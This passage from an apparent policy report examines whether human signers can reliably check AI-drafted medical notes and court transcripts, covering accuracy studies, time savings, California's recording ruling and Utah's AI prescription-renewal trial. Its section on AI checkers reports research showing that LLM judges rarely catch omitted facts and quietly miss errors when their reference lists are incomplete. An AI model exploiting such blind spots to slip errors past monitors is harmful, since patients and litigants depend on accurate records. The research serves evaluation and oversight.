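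These cases show that false statements as serious as a wrong diagnosis have passed through clinics whose staff were supposed to check the notes. They can't show how often signers miss errors, because people who find a mistake are more likely to contact Healthwatch than people whose notes are correct, and nobody reports a mistake they haven't noticed. Patients are probably better at spotting a drug they never took than an instruction that was left out of the note.

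*Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* (Pickover, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England has asked regulators to set standards of best practice. Meanwhile, it has become more important in Britain whether the signer can be relied on. NHS England's 2025 guidance treated scribes that summarize consultations as probably being medical devices. Fox and colleagues report that, under guidance the medicines regulator published in July 2026, these scribes are not devices if a clinician reviews the summary. The products are therefore exempt from device regulation because of clinician review, the same check that failed in the Healthwatch cases.

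### Court reporters and unfamiliar speech

A court reporter's certificate can be wrong because the reporter did not understand the speaker, a problem that rarely affects a doctor's own note. In *Testifying while Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld, Hancock and Clark (2019) had 27 court reporters who worked in Philadelphia transcribe recorded sentences in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. Reporters must reach at least 95% accuracy on a standard test to be certified.

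The reporters got 82.9% of the words in these sentences right, but only 59.5% of the sentences entirely right. About 31% of their transcriptions changed who did what, when, or where. One speaker said, "He don't be in that neighborhood," meaning that the man isn't usually there. A reporter wrote, "We going to be in this neighborhood." If an alibi witness had said this about a defendant, the error would have placed the defendant at the scene.

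The test was harder than a hearing in some ways, because the reporters heard isolated sentences without the context of a case and could not ask anyone to repeat an answer. But when asked to paraphrase the sentences, they did so correctly only about a third of the time. Many of the errors therefore came from not understanding the dialect, and a reporter who thinks she has understood an answer has no reason to interrupt.

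Adding software may not help. In the older Stanford tests, speech recognition also made more errors with Black speakers. If the software and the certifier have trouble with the same sentences, the software will leave the errors that she is least likely to fix. A draft that matches what she misheard could even make her more confident in the error.

Tests on legal recordings suggest that transcription software's accuracy depends heavily on the audio. In *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings*, Saadany, Breslin and colleagues (2022) adapted a general speech recognizer by adding legal language and common courtroom phrases. This lowered its word error rate and prevented some serious mistakes with legal terms. But appeal hearings like these are relatively easy to transcribe, since lawyers usually speak in turn and no witnesses testify.

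Loakes (2024) tested several systems on much worse audio, similar to a covert police recording. Some transcribed a clear recording without errors, but the best system on the indistinct one, a version of Whisper, got only half of the speech right. Newer software has probably improved on both results. A trial court's audio would usually fall between the two recordings in quality, because the court has microphones but witnesses may mumble, cry or talk over a lawyer.

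Mistakes by human transcribers also distort the word error rate, which treats the human transcript as correct. An evaluator who used the Philadelphia reporter's version as the standard would mark software wrong for correctly writing "He don't be in that neighborhood."

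## Time, money and staff shortages

Most rules on sign-off let signers decide how long to spend on a draft, but in practice this often depends on their schedules. A doctor with a full waiting room and a court reporter with a backlog of transcripts have reasons to check less, even though their legal duties haven't changed. AI tools can ease that pressure by saving time, or make it worse if managers fill the saved time with more work.

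### How much time AI scribes save

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (JAMA, April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. They calculated the difference between the changes in the two groups' working time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that altered both groups' work equally, such as a new records system.

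The scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a reduction of about 10%. Part of that saving seems to be an avoided increase, since in the raw averages their documentation time fell by about seven minutes while their colleagues' rose by about seven. These averages are rough because the "after" period at each site began when the first clinician got a scribe, and some users got theirs later.

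Total time in the electronic record fell slightly less, by 13 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as checking documentation for accuracy and answering patients' messages, but they did not measure this.

At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so users may have been people who expected to benefit. Only 32% of users used the scribe for at least half their visits, and they saved more time, about 27 minutes.

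*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Physicians with Nabla cut their time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the group without a scribe. The 1.7% reduction with DAX was too small to distinguish from chance. The margins of error for the two products overlap widely, so the trial does not establish that Nabla saves more time. Physicians assigned a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits, which probably made both effects look smaller.

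Physicians with either scribe also reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the JAMA study, said the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout found in other studies, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Correcting a note may be less tiring than writing one. In that case, requiring doctors to compare every line with their memory of the visit could remove some of the relief.

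### How long it takes to read the drafts

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in a day, the scribe drafts a 600-word note for each, and she reads 240 words a minute:

reading time = 20 × 600 / 240 = 50 minutes

Fifty minutes of careful reading is about three times the 16 minutes that scribe users saved, but it wouldn't necessarily cancel out the saving. The 16 minutes is what remained after whatever checking the users did, and doctors also had to write and check their notes before they had scribes. Scribe users still spent about 154 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Fifty minutes of reading would fit into that, leaving 104 minutes for corrections and for the parts of the note they wrote themselves. A doctor who used the scribe in only a third of her visits, as in the trial, would have about seven drafts to read, which would take 17 minutes.

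Neither study measured how much of the documentation time users spent reading drafts. It is therefore unclear, even from editing rates, whether users saved time while still reading every draft in full or saved some of it by skimming and so checking less.

The time for reading is most at risk when a clinic uses the saving to book more patients. Suppose the doctor used to spend eight minutes on each of her 20 notes, or 160 minutes a day, close to the average in the JAMA study. The scribe cuts this to 7.2 minutes, including 2.5 minutes to read the draft, and saves her 16 minutes a day. The clinic then adds 15-minute visits. She can work later, or she can go home at her old time and read less:

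| Extra visits a day | Her day if she reads every draft in full | Reading time per note if she leaves at her old time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes shorter | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| 1 | 6 minutes longer | 2 minutes 12 seconds |
| 2 | 28 minutes longer | 1 minute 13 seconds |
| 3 | 51 minutes longer | 18 seconds |

In 18 seconds, a clinician can read about 72 words of a 600-word note. She could make time to read more by spending less time on other work, such as the visits themselves, but patients notice a rushed visit sooner than an unread note.

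### Extra visits and higher bills

The clinics in the JAMA study did not fill the saved time in this way. Scribe users gained about half a visit a week relative to their colleagues, not two or three a day. Both groups saw fewer patients than before, but the scribe users' numbers fell by less. None of the five organizations made clinicians book extra patients in return for a scribe.

Other practices may behave differently. Academic clinicians see fewer patients than most doctors in private practice, whose income depends more directly on the number of visits. The study's most reliable estimates also cover only the first five months with a scribe, and managers may need longer to redesign schedules.

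Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that an AI scribe brought in an extra $167 per clinician each month at Medicare's rates. A mid-range scribe costs about $100 a month, so after paying for training and support a clinic might barely break even. Managers so far have a financial reason to increase that return by adding visits or billing more for each one.

Medicare pays more for visits with more complex care, and the note has to support the level the doctor bills. Rotenstein and colleagues think some of the extra revenue may have come from fuller notes that supported higher levels, as an earlier study at a single site suggested. But the extra visits alone could account for most of the money. Half a visit a week is about two a month, so the extra $167 a month works out at roughly $79 per extra visit.

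Billing more for a fuller note is legitimate if the note records work the doctor did and used to leave out. The risk comes from drafts that include too much. If a patient mentions her knee in passing and the AI scribe lists knee pain as a problem the doctor assessed, the note may seem to support a higher bill. Deleting the line takes the doctor time and may also reduce the clinic's payment. In terms of the Hand formula, a busy schedule raises the burden of checking but doesn't change the risk to the patient.

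### Compulsory scribes

Clinicians may not always be free to work without an AI scribe. Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, treats mandatory use as still to come and calls for rules on patients' privacy and control over recordings before then. In the JAMA study, by contrast, some of the health systems restricted scribes to clinicians who had enough patients or were nominated by their leaders.

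Doctors in the randomized trial chose not to use their assigned AI scribe in about two-thirds of visits. A doctor may leave the software off because a patient is distressed, an interpreter is in the room, or she can write a short note faster herself. If an employer required every visit to be recorded unless the patient refused, doctors would lose that choice.

She could still reject the draft. The signature rules require her to confirm that the note is accurate, and an employer cannot release her from that duty by making the software compulsory. But she would then have to write the note from scratch, when her schedule may only allow time to correct one. If writing it takes ten minutes and the clinic has allowed seven, she loses three minutes of her lunch or evening, so it is easier to fix the worst sentence and sign the rest.

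The effect could be strongest for the doctors the scribe works worst for. If it handles a doctor's accent or her patients' language poorly, she gets more bad drafts than her colleagues and loses more time rejecting them. She can stop using the scribe if it is voluntary, but if it is compulsory, she has to persuade a manager that her drafts are worse, and her lightly edited notes could make the drafts look fine.

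### Hearings without a court reporter

Clinics always have a doctor available to sign the note, even if she is in a hurry, but many California courts have had nobody to make the record. According to a state commission cited in the California Supreme Court ruling *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* (Guerrero, 2026), more than a million family, probate and larger civil hearings and trials took place in the year to March 2024 without any official means of producing a transcript. The commission estimated that over 70% of proceedings in those categories had no official record. Los Angeles County alone held more than 332,000 hearings without one in 2023, and Santa Clara County was averaging nearly 290 a day in 2024.

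The missing record matters most to people who want to appeal. An appeal court presumes that the trial judge was right, so the person appealing has to show from the record that the judge made a mistake. Without a record, most appeals fail before anyone considers the merits. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a nonprofit that handles appeals for survivors of abuse, said it had turned away dozens of people for this reason, including some whose accounts suggested a good case. Its senior managing attorney, Cory Hernandez, told the Los Angeles Times (*No transcript, no appeal*, 2024) that the lack of court reporters particularly harmed women, and women of color most of all.

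The parties can try to reconstruct a hearing in a "settled statement," a summary of the testimony that the judge approves after hearing any objections. The process is slow and relies on people's memories, and one side may have a strong reason to remember the hearing differently.

Other states have found ways to manage with fewer stenographers. Government Technology reported that Iowa had begun to allow voice writers, while Kentucky has long used audiovisual recordings as its official record and has no court reporters of any type. Most courtrooms in the four California counties that the nonprofits sued also seem to have had recording equipment. But section 69957 of the state's Government Code allowed courts to use it for the official record only in smaller civil cases, misdemeanors and infractions, and only if no reporter was available. Judges could not record child custody disputes or hearings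 on domestic violence restraining orders.

Wealthier people could hire a private reporter. In *Jameson v. Desta* (2018), the state supreme court had ordered trial courts to provide reporters on request for people too poor to pay, but the courts often had none to send. A litigant without a reporter could postpone the hearing or go ahead with no record. In Contra Costa and San Diego counties, a postponement could last several months, and for some people the court still had no reporter on the new date. A legal aid lawyer in San Diego said more than half of her organization's clients who faced this choice went ahead without a reporter.

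### The California Supreme Court's ruling

The Family Violence Appellate Project and Bay Area Legal Aid sued in December 2024. Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told* (2026) reports that their lawyer argued at the June 3, 2026 hearing that the recording ban violated the state constitution when a court had no reporter and a litigant could not afford one. The justices ruled unanimously for the two organizations on August 10.

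Chief Justice Guerrero left section 69957's ban in place but held that courts must read an exception into it for people who cannot afford a private reporter. She relied on an old common-law power that lets courts waive fees and other obstacles for poor litigants, even if a statute doesn't mention them. If such a litigant asks for an official record, the court must now provide a reporter or, if none is available, record the hearing electronically. Guerrero wrote that a court "has no discretion to decline to do so." She also doubted that the legislature could constitutionally take the common-law power away, which At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) calls a "not-too-subtle warning."

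Many people can benefit from the exception because it depends on whether they can afford a private reporter, not on a fixed standard of poverty. Someone who can pay ordinary court fees may still qualify.

Court reporters' associations and a union opposed the lawsuit. They blamed the shortage at least partly on courts' hiring and spending, and expected the supply of reporters to grow as California licensed voice writers and reporters from other states. One San Diego reporter disputed that his court was turning poor litigants away. The associations also argued that recordings were unreliable, citing statements from reporters and a family lawyer that microphones missed some speakers and that staff monitoring the equipment had other duties.

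The argument about supply is a good reason to keep recruiting reporters, and under the ruling the statute still forbids the court to record a hearing if a reporter is available. But a parent who needs a custody order this month can't wait for next year's graduates. The argument about quality compares a recording with a stenographer's transcript, and these litigants were getting neither. Guerrero declined to decide which method was better, because a recording "is better than no record at all." The rule was meant to protect the accuracy of the record, but it had left hundreds of thousands of hearings without one.

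Three of the four courts had already begun to record some hearings under their own orders. Los Angeles had allowed it from September 2024 if the judge made six findings, including that the case involved a fundamental right or liberty. The supreme court held that these orders were too narrow. Four days later, Santa Clara withdrew its order and said it would follow the ruling, according to the *Order Rescinding the General Order re Operation of Electronic Recording Equipment* (Santa Clara County Superior Court, 2026). By November, people in certain Los Angeles cases could request an official audio record if they had no official reporter and couldn't afford a private one, according to *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings* (Dangelantonio, 2026).

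### From recording to transcript

Appeal judges usually work from a transcript, which someone has to make from the recording. The California ruling did not settle who pays for this. At the Lectern points out that the court has never decided when a poor litigant in a civil case can get a free transcript. Moghtaderi (2026), in *California's court recording mandate leaves questions unanswered*, also asks whether a recording alone gives people meaningful access to justice.

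Victims in England and Wales have paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for court transcripts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts*. A pilot there will test whether the government's own AI transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, can reduce the time and cost while meeting the required standard of accuracy.

Savings are limited if a person still has to check the whole transcript. Court News Ohio described a court that bought speech recognition software because its reporter, Riedel, was "being overwhelmed with waves of transcript requests." The software types a draft, but the judge, Andrew Ballard, said that "nothing is certified straight from AI." Riedel reads the draft while listening to the audio.

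Checking the transcript of a five-hour hearing against the full recording takes at least five hours at normal speed. The software saves Riedel much of the typing but doesn't shorten the listening, so listening will make up more of the remaining cost as drafts improve. A court that wants cheaper transcripts will be tempted to let its reporters play the audio faster or replay only the doubtful passages. Both save time, but replaying only the doubtful passages misses errors that look plausible on the page.

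Lawyers in Texas can save even more because, since *In re Hughey*, they have not needed a certified reporter to prepare the transcript of a recorded deposition. ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) predicts that this change will increase the use of AI. A lawyer who orders a cheap draft now has to decide how many hours to spend checking it against the recording, and the client, who pays for those hours, may prefer that the lawyer skip the check.

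Ireland's Courts Service has avoided much of the expense by limiting what its AI transcripts are used for. Its DAR AI Assistant, a €170,000 project, helps judges and staff find passages in long recordings and is not intended to replace outside transcription companies. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that staff tested it on recordings from courthouses around the country and found that poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. The service gave the word error rate as 2.2%, although the published count of 585 errors in more than 30,000 words works out to slightly less than 2%. Either rate means several mistakes on a typical page.

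That is good enough for a search tool. A judge who wants one exchange from a five-hour sitting can find it in the text and then listen to those few minutes. The service tells users to check the text against the audio before relying on it, which takes little time when only one passage matters. However, the judge may never find an exchange that the software left out.

### What courts expect AI to save

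Courts are short of other staff as well as court reporters. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises American state courts, surveys judges and court staff with the research institute of Thomson Reuters, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Thomson Reuters reported that 68% of respondents in the 2025 survey said their courts had been short of staff in the past year. The figure in 2026 was more than half, according to NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*, and respondents expected the shortages to continue mainly among clerks. A quarter said their courts' other resources had shrunk over two years, while 15% said they had grown.

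Respondents from these courts expected AI to save them an average of nine hours a week within five years, more than a fifth of a 40-hour week. Their greatest concerns included overreliance on AI and the loss of skills it could cause. In October 2026, the center turned to transcription. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes AI-assisted transcription as a promising way for courts to make transcripts more available.

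The nine hours are a forecast by people who mostly use AI for drafting, editing and research. Doctors using AI scribes saved a measured 16 minutes for each eight hours with patients, which suggests some caution. AI may well save more time in courts, where some of the work is more routine, and the tools have improved since the researchers collected their data. But budgets often include savings before they have been achieved. If a court left two clerk positions empty because it expected to save nine hours per person and then saved only three, the remaining staff would have more drafts to check and less time to check them.

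## Ways to strengthen, move or replace the signature

When staff have more drafts to check and less time to check them, a clinic or court can make each check faster, hand part of it to software, or check only some of the documents. Utah is testing a bigger change, in which doctors may eventually stop approving each prescription renewal. Most of these arrangements can support a signature under existing law, but few could replace one.

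### Links to the recording

Software can link each sentence of a draft to the moment in the recording it came from, as For The Record's courtroom software already does for transcripts. In the insulin case, the doctor would click on "50 units" and hear herself say "fifteen." She wouldn't have to rely on her memory, which matters most if she signs days later.

Playing every clip would take too long. If a 600-word note has 40 sentences and each clip lasts ten seconds, playing them all would take almost seven minutes, or $20 of a doctor's time at $3 a minute. Five clips covering only the doses and allergies would take 50 seconds and cost $2.50.

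Links to the audio should help doctors catch fabrications, because a sentence with no matching audio is suspect even before anyone plays the recording. But software can link a false sentence to real speech. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, when AI scribes invented examinations in notes of telephone calls, they had rewritten the patients' own accounts as findings. A doctor who saw a link beside such a finding might assume that the recording supported it.

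Omissions are even harder to catch, since the note has no sentence to click. Software could highlight the parts of the conversation that the note doesn't use, but most of a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so the doctor would have to search through small talk for the missing symptom.

The case for links is mostly based on how errors arise. A direct test would plant known errors in drafts and compare doctors who have the links with doctors who don't. Signers can use the links without any change in the law. The recording could replace the signed text only if the law made the recording the official record, as it is in Kentucky's courts. That would not work for a medical chart, because the next doctor can't listen to every earlier visit.

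### Prompts for drugs and allergies

Before the doctor signs, software can prompt her to confirm the items most likely to hurt the patient if they are wrong. Drugs and allergies are an obvious place to start, since errors involving them were the largest group in the Fox study.

Doctors are likely to click through a prompt like "Confirm insulin 50 units?" as quickly as they click "Sign". A better prompt would hide the dose and have the doctor type it. If she typed 15, the software could show her that the draft had 50. This takes a few seconds per drug, so a clinic might reserve it for drugs like insulin and blood thinners, where a wrong dose can do harm quickly. With too many prompts, doctors would start copying the dose from elsewhere on the screen.

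A prompt based on the draft also fails if the draft leaves out a drug. Taking the drug list from the patient's existing chart avoids this, except for drugs the doctor started that day.

Requiring the doctor to type the dose gives better evidence of checking than a click does, and a hospital could add this prompt to its signature process now. But it would verify only the dose. CMS would have to let doctors authenticate some entries and leave the rest marked as unverified before such prompts could replace the signature on the whole note.

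### Logs of how long a draft was open

An audit log can record when the signer opened a draft, what she changed, whether she played the audio and when she signed. The signer does no extra work and storage costs little, but someone has to examine the logs. UTHealth Houston lists three patterns that auditors can find in the data: rapid sign-off, identically structured notes, and billing codes that don't match the complexity of the patients' cases.

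Logs can show a two-second sign-off, but a long time on screen doesn't prove that anyone read the note. If an employer set a minimum time, doctors could open a note and answer messages until the "Sign" button became available.

Logs are more useful for judging a clinic than for judging an individual. If the typical time spent on a note fell from 90 seconds to 20 after managers added two visits a day, the new schedule would be the likely cause. Managers may hesitate to collect such evidence because a patient's lawyer could ask for it. Many states protect a hospital's internal quality reviews from disclosure in lawsuits, but usually not the original records used in them.

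The law would have to define what counts as review before a log could replace a signer's statement that she reviewed a document. Minnesota's failed bill was a partial step because it would have required courts to record who checked an AI transcript and how.

### Keeping the audio and the draft

Some AI scribes store no audio, and others delete it after a set time. UTHealth Houston treats the lack of a clear retention or deletion policy as a warning sign, but it also advises caution about storing recordings.

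An audio recording of a 15-minute visit takes up about four megabytes at modest quality, so 4,000 visits a year would fit on a small memory card. The bigger problem is privacy, since a thief who broke into the system could hear thousands of patients talk about their health and families.

For a patient, the recording is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The patient in the insulin case went into the hospital two weeks after her visit. The recording would be gone by then if the clinic deleted audio after seven days, but if it kept audio for 30 days, her family would have about two weeks to ask for it, assuming they knew it existed. A litigant who doubts a deposition transcript needs the recording for the same reason. Retained police drafts let a defense lawyer see what the officer changed.

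The same files are evidence against the signer. The audio would show that the doctor said 15, the draft would show that the software wrote 50, and the log would show that she signed in two seconds. The files can also protect a careful signer. A doctor accused of never mentioning a drug's side effects could play the recording of her explaining them.

American courts can penalize someone who destroys evidence after they should have expected a lawsuit, but routine deletion before then is usually lawful. A clinic that worries about what its recordings would reveal therefore has a reason to delete them early. If clinics can choose whether to keep recordings, those with the most careless signers may keep the fewest.

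A law could require every clinic to keep recordings for the same period, give patients a right to the audio, and stop deletion when a patient disputes the note. A stored recording still would not replace the signature, because nobody would have confirmed that the note matches the audio.

### AI checkers for patient messages

A second AI model can check a draft before a person sees it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages at Stanford, where a clinician decides whether to use each draft. The checker looked for 59 types of error, and one version could also see up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies to them.

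A physician reviewed 100 drafts and found errors in 57. The researchers had chosen about half the drafts because a checker had flagged them, so 57% is not the error rate for drafts in general. The basic checker flagged 43 drafts and the version with past replies flagged 36, but the second version was better at identifying specific errors. It found 58% of the errors the physician had labeled, compared with 29% for the basic checker. The physician agreed with 44% of the errors it reported, up from 23%, so more than half were still false alarms by the physician's standard.

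Both versions had trouble with local procedures, such as which staff should handle which requests. Many clinics never write these rules down, so a checker has nothing to compare the draft with.

Clinicians in the study had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts. The better checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those and 0.69 in the ones they had discarded, so clinicians seem to be good at rejecting bad drafts. Subtle omissions, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts. This fits the idea that people miss omissions, but the evidence is weak. The used drafts had only 36 errors in total, so one error more or less could account for each of these differences in share.

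### Checkers and omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests more directly whether AI checkers notice what is missing. The researchers built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or changed one in the other 202. They gave both notes to checkers of eight designs and recorded how often each scored the faulty copy lower. Guessing would give 50%.

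The checkers got 79% to 94% of the pairs right for added or altered facts, but 50% to 63% for omissions. The checker that Composo, the lead researcher's company, uses in its own evaluation service got 52% on omissions, a weakness the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

According to the researchers, an omission leaves the checker no sentence to compare with the transcript. Telling Composo's checker to report omissions raised its score by only about five percentage points.

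A different procedure helped more. The software first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. The researchers tested this as a series of separate steps and as a single long prompt, which cost about a tenth as much per note. The separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. The single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 notes had an omission, those rates would give:

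| Checker | Faulty notes flagged | Faulty notes missed | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 25 | 75 | 24 |
| Single prompt | 37 | 63 | 56 |

A clinic could not rely on these rates, because the thresholds that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial scribes. Both methods also failed when the researchers removed only the main mention of a fact that appeared in two places. For example, a note's conclusion could refer to an examination finding that was missing from the examination section.

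Doctors may not do much better. In an experiment the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether omissions or other kinds. A flag that names a missing fact gives a doctor something specific to check. But if the software marks the other notes "no problems found," she may read them less closely, and in the example 63 or 75 of those notes have an omission.

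A checker also depends on the record it receives. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell that a cited document was out of date. When the researchers gave the models a list of replaced documents with some entries removed, the models caught fewer outdated citations than with no list, usually without comment. Medical transcripts may cause a similar problem. If speech recognition drops the "no" from "no chest pain," a checker that relies on the transcript will approve a note that wrongly reports chest pain.

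CMS requires a responsible person to authenticate each entry, so an automated checker can't do it. To change that, regulators would have to set a maximum rate for each kind of missed error, test the checker on notes from the AI scribe it will be used with, and decide whether the checker's vendor is liable for errors it misses.

### How many notes to sample

A clinic can also have someone check a random sample of notes carefully instead of relying on a quick look at each one. The sample has to be large enough to find uncommon errors. If a proportion *p* of notes contain a certain error and the reviewer checks *n* of them, then:

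chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an error in 1% of notes, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, so the clinic has to check 299 notes. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error she sees. If she misses some, the sample has to be larger:

| Notes with the error | Reviewer catches every error | Catches half | Catches a quarter |
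|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

Suppose a clinic produces 30,000 notes a year and 300 contain the error. Checking a sample of 299 notes for three minutes each would take about 15 hours and cost roughly $2,700, while checking all 30,000 would cost $270,000. But the sample would contain only about three of the faulty notes. The other 297 or so would stay in patients' records unless the clinic used what it learned to search for them.

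By checking a sample of notes, managers can learn that a scribe confuses "fifteen" with "fifty," but the next doctor still can't be sure that a particular dose is right. If sampling replaced signatures, the law would have to let hospitals certify a process instead of each entry, and the chart would have to show which notes nobody had checked. For federal court transcripts, Congress would also have to decide whether an unchecked page should still be presumed correct unless someone proves otherwise.

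### Sorting notes by risk

A clinic can reduce the danger by having doctors read high-risk notes in full and check only a sample of the rest. High-risk notes might include those from visits where the doctor changed a drug, those for patients on insulin, and specialist notes that other clinicians will rely on. Doctors then spend their time where an error would do the most harm, as the Hand formula suggests.

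The weak point of reviewing notes by risk is how they are sorted. If the AI scribe leaves insulin out of a draft and the software sorts notes by their content, the faulty note goes into the low-risk group. The clinic should instead sort notes by the patient's chart and the type of visit, and check a sample of the low-risk group often enough to find out whether the sorting works.

A court could similarly require full certification for criminal trials and accept unchecked draft transcripts of routine scheduling hearings. Legislators would have to define the risk groups, since a hospital or court under financial pressure has a reason to call too many documents low-risk.

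### Corrections by patients and witnesses

The person who spoke can also check the document. A witness in a federal deposition may have 30 days to review the transcript, and in Texas the opposing party can challenge it afterwards. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets American patients ask a provider to correct their records. The provider generally has 60 days to respond and can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete. If it refuses, the patient can have a statement of disagreement added to the record.

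Having patients check their notes costs the clinic little because they do it unpaid. Cases collected by Healthwatch England show that patients can catch serious errors, such as a note listing a drug they never took. But a patient may be too ill to read the note, may not understand its terms, or may not know that the doctor's reasoning is missing. And 60 days is far too long if a colleague could act on a wrong dose the next day.

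CMS's ban on auto-authentication means a hospital can't treat a doctor's silence as approval, and a patient's silence is even weaker evidence that a note is right. If a law relied on patients, they would have to get the recording and actively confirm the note, and the entry would have to be marked as unconfirmed until they replied. Someone with medical training would still have to vouch for the diagnosis.

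### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system from the company Doctronic that uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days without a doctor approving each renewal. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, and can't start a new drug or change a dose.

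The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It phases out individual review in three steps:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
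| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first phase longer. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This makes sense because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills are weak evidence about antidepressants. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

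The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the program from news reports of its January 2026 launch. Eleven members asked the state to halt it, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In its letter, the board warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state's AI policy office refused to suspend the trial, finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care," according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. The office and the board later set up a joint working group.

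### Results from the first phase

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewing physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed that request. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

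The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it did not cover renewals that the first physician had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. When the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. The company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, but that might also let through more that a doctor should stop.

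According to Fortune (2026), Doctronic also says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care visits, not from renewals, and the company's founders co-wrote the study.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In August, doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the results so far only show how the AI performs with a doctor checking it.

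### Who is responsible for an AI renewal

In Utah, each prescription renewal still carries a physician's name and goes out under her license. She approves it directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. In the later phases, her name would appear on renewals she had never seen, so it would identify someone responsible but would no longer mean that she had considered that patient.

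The state agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she does not deal directly with patients or other providers. This is hard to reconcile with the policy office's statement that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched." Patients can still sue. Doctronic can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms for users, and it must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. It says it has such a policy.

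These terms are almost the reverse of those in many AI scribe contracts, which leave the signing clinician to pay. But they don't settle how a court would divide the blame. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said courts have yet to decide whether the company behind the AI is as responsible as a signing doctor would be, largely because nobody has asked them to.

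In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which AI from another company, Nolla Health, can write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. The company can apply to have prescriptions reviewed after they are issued only if the doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI never misses a condition that should stop it from prescribing. Full review resumes if there is a severe adverse event.

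A similar trial for medical notes would also need federal permission. Utah can suspend its own rules, but CMS would have to change or waive the federal hospital signature rule before a hospital could file AI notes that no doctor had approved. Regulators would also need a way to decide when the AI was good enough. A doctor can say whether they would renew a prescription, but two doctors who heard the same conversation may disagree about what belongs in the note.
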